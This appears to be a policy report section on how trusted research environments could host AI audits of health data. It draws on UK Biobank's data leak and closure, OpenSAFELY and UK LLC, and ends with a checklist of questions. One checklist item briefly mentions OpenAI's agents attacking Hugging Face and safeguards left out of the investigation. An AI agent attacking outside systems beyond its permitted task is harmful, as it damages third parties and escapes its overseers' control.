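Data holders could supply better evidence than a count of breaches. OpenSAFELY reports why its checkers reject requests, which shows that trained researchers make mistakes and that the checks catch at least some of them. A TRE could also add a few deliberately unsafe tables to its checkers' queue and publish how many they missed. To test its monitoring, it could put a file of invented records on a public website and measure how long staff took to find it.

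### What stricter systems prevent

A stricter system would rule out some of UK Biobank's failures by design. On OpenSAFELY, someone with a borrowed account would see summary tables instead of patients' records, and would need two checkers' approval to take the tables out. Researchers there can't accidentally publish records with their code, because they have only mock data on their own computers. In the Dutch student-grant audit, Statistics Netherlands gave the auditors only rounded totals, so they had no record of any student's origin to leak.

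These protections work even if users are dishonest, but they depend on the staff and suppliers who run the systems. They also cover only the records that stay inside those systems. NHS England, Public Health Scotland and SAIL, which links health records in Wales, all send data to UK Biobank. However strict these organisations are with their own users, the safety of any copy they send out depends on the recipient's rules.

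Strictness has a price, which differs a good deal between systems.

| Route | Time and money | Obstacle for an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | £25,000 per project; checkers answered 91% of release requests within a week | It rules out neural networks and large language models |
| Honest Broker Service, Northern Ireland | Up to 20 working days to check final results | It withholds counts below 10 |
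| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Up to six months for a decision on a permit | The model's owner can refuse to take part |
| UK Biobank's platform | Closed for more than six months in 2026 | It plans to allow no results out at first and to restrict uploads |

OpenSAFELY, the safest system in the table for patients' records, is also the least useful for testing modern AI. It protects records by limiting users to a few well-understood methods, and an evaluator can't bring in a neural network without weakening that protection. UK LLC faced a similar choice and banned pre-trained models altogether. A clean record at either would therefore be little evidence of how safely a TRE can host an AI audit, because neither lets an evaluator bring in the kind of model being audited.

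UK Biobank's closure also shows that lax rules can delay researchers more than strict ones. The output check that UK Biobank postponed would have slowed everyone a little, but its absence led to a shutdown that stopped everyone's work for months. Researchers wrote in about missed or threatened deadlines for theses, paid projects and funded research. Collins promised every project a six-month extension. That may be enough for a study of heart disease, but an audit of a commercial model can lose its purpose if the company replaces the model in the meantime.

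### Audits that never happen

A leak makes headlines, but usually only the evaluator knows when a data holder refuses an audit or takes a year to approve one. Data holders are therefore likely to be too cautious, because their managers have to answer for every leak but not for the faults that an audit would have found.

In the London eye-screening audit, one system's detection rate for referable disease was 7.1 percentage points lower in Black patients than in White patients. If a screening programme relied on that system for 1,000 Black patients with referable disease each year, it would miss about 71 more cases than if there were no gap, most of them milder. A seven-month delay in discovering the gap would account for about 41 of those cases, and the patients would not know that an audit could have helped them.

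The harms from missed diagnoses and leaked records can't be measured on a single scale. A leak can also reduce the data available for future audits if people withdraw, though few did so at UK Biobank. It wrote to about 425,000 participants, and by 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were leaving because of the incident, or about 1 in 2,700. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to slightly more withdrawals. But UK Biobank's participants volunteered to support research. Patients whose records enter a registry automatically may be less forgiving, and some may become reluctant to share information with their doctors.

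The committee wants UK Biobank to have "minimal tolerance for risk" in data security. It acknowledges that restrictions make research less useful, but a board that measures only leaks cannot tell when its restrictions are too strict. Data holders should publish their breaches, but also how many audits they refuse, why, and how long their decisions take. A regulator could then see whether a hospital turns down evaluators more often than it turns down other researchers.

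### Questions to ask about a proposed arrangement

An evaluator or data holder can use the following questions to judge a planned audit. Each comes from something that has already gone wrong.

1. Does someone check every file that leaves, whatever the user calls it? UK Biobank blocked its own files but let altered copies out as results.
2. Could an unapproved person use an approved person's account? This happened at two hospitals, and UK Biobank learned of it only after the data was on sale.
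3. Who has copies outside the secure environment, and has anyone verified that old ones are gone? About 700 institutions never confirmed that they had deleted UK Biobank's data.
4. How would the data holder discover a leak if nobody reported it? UK Biobank's monitoring missed the listings.
5. Has anyone independent tested the protections? UK Biobank followed the Five Safes on paper while nobody checked the files that left.
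6. Does the permission cover this audit, and do the people who supplied the records know about it? NHS England paused the Foresight project after GPs objected that they had not been told.
7. Who can exclude a question or remove a finding? OpenAI kept the question of whether its safeguards had worked out of the investigation into its agents' attack on Hugging Face.
8. Can the model come in, and what happens to the audit if the rules change or the system closes? UK LLC went from admitting pre-trained models to banning them within six months, and UK Biobank's closure cut off analyses in the middle of a run.
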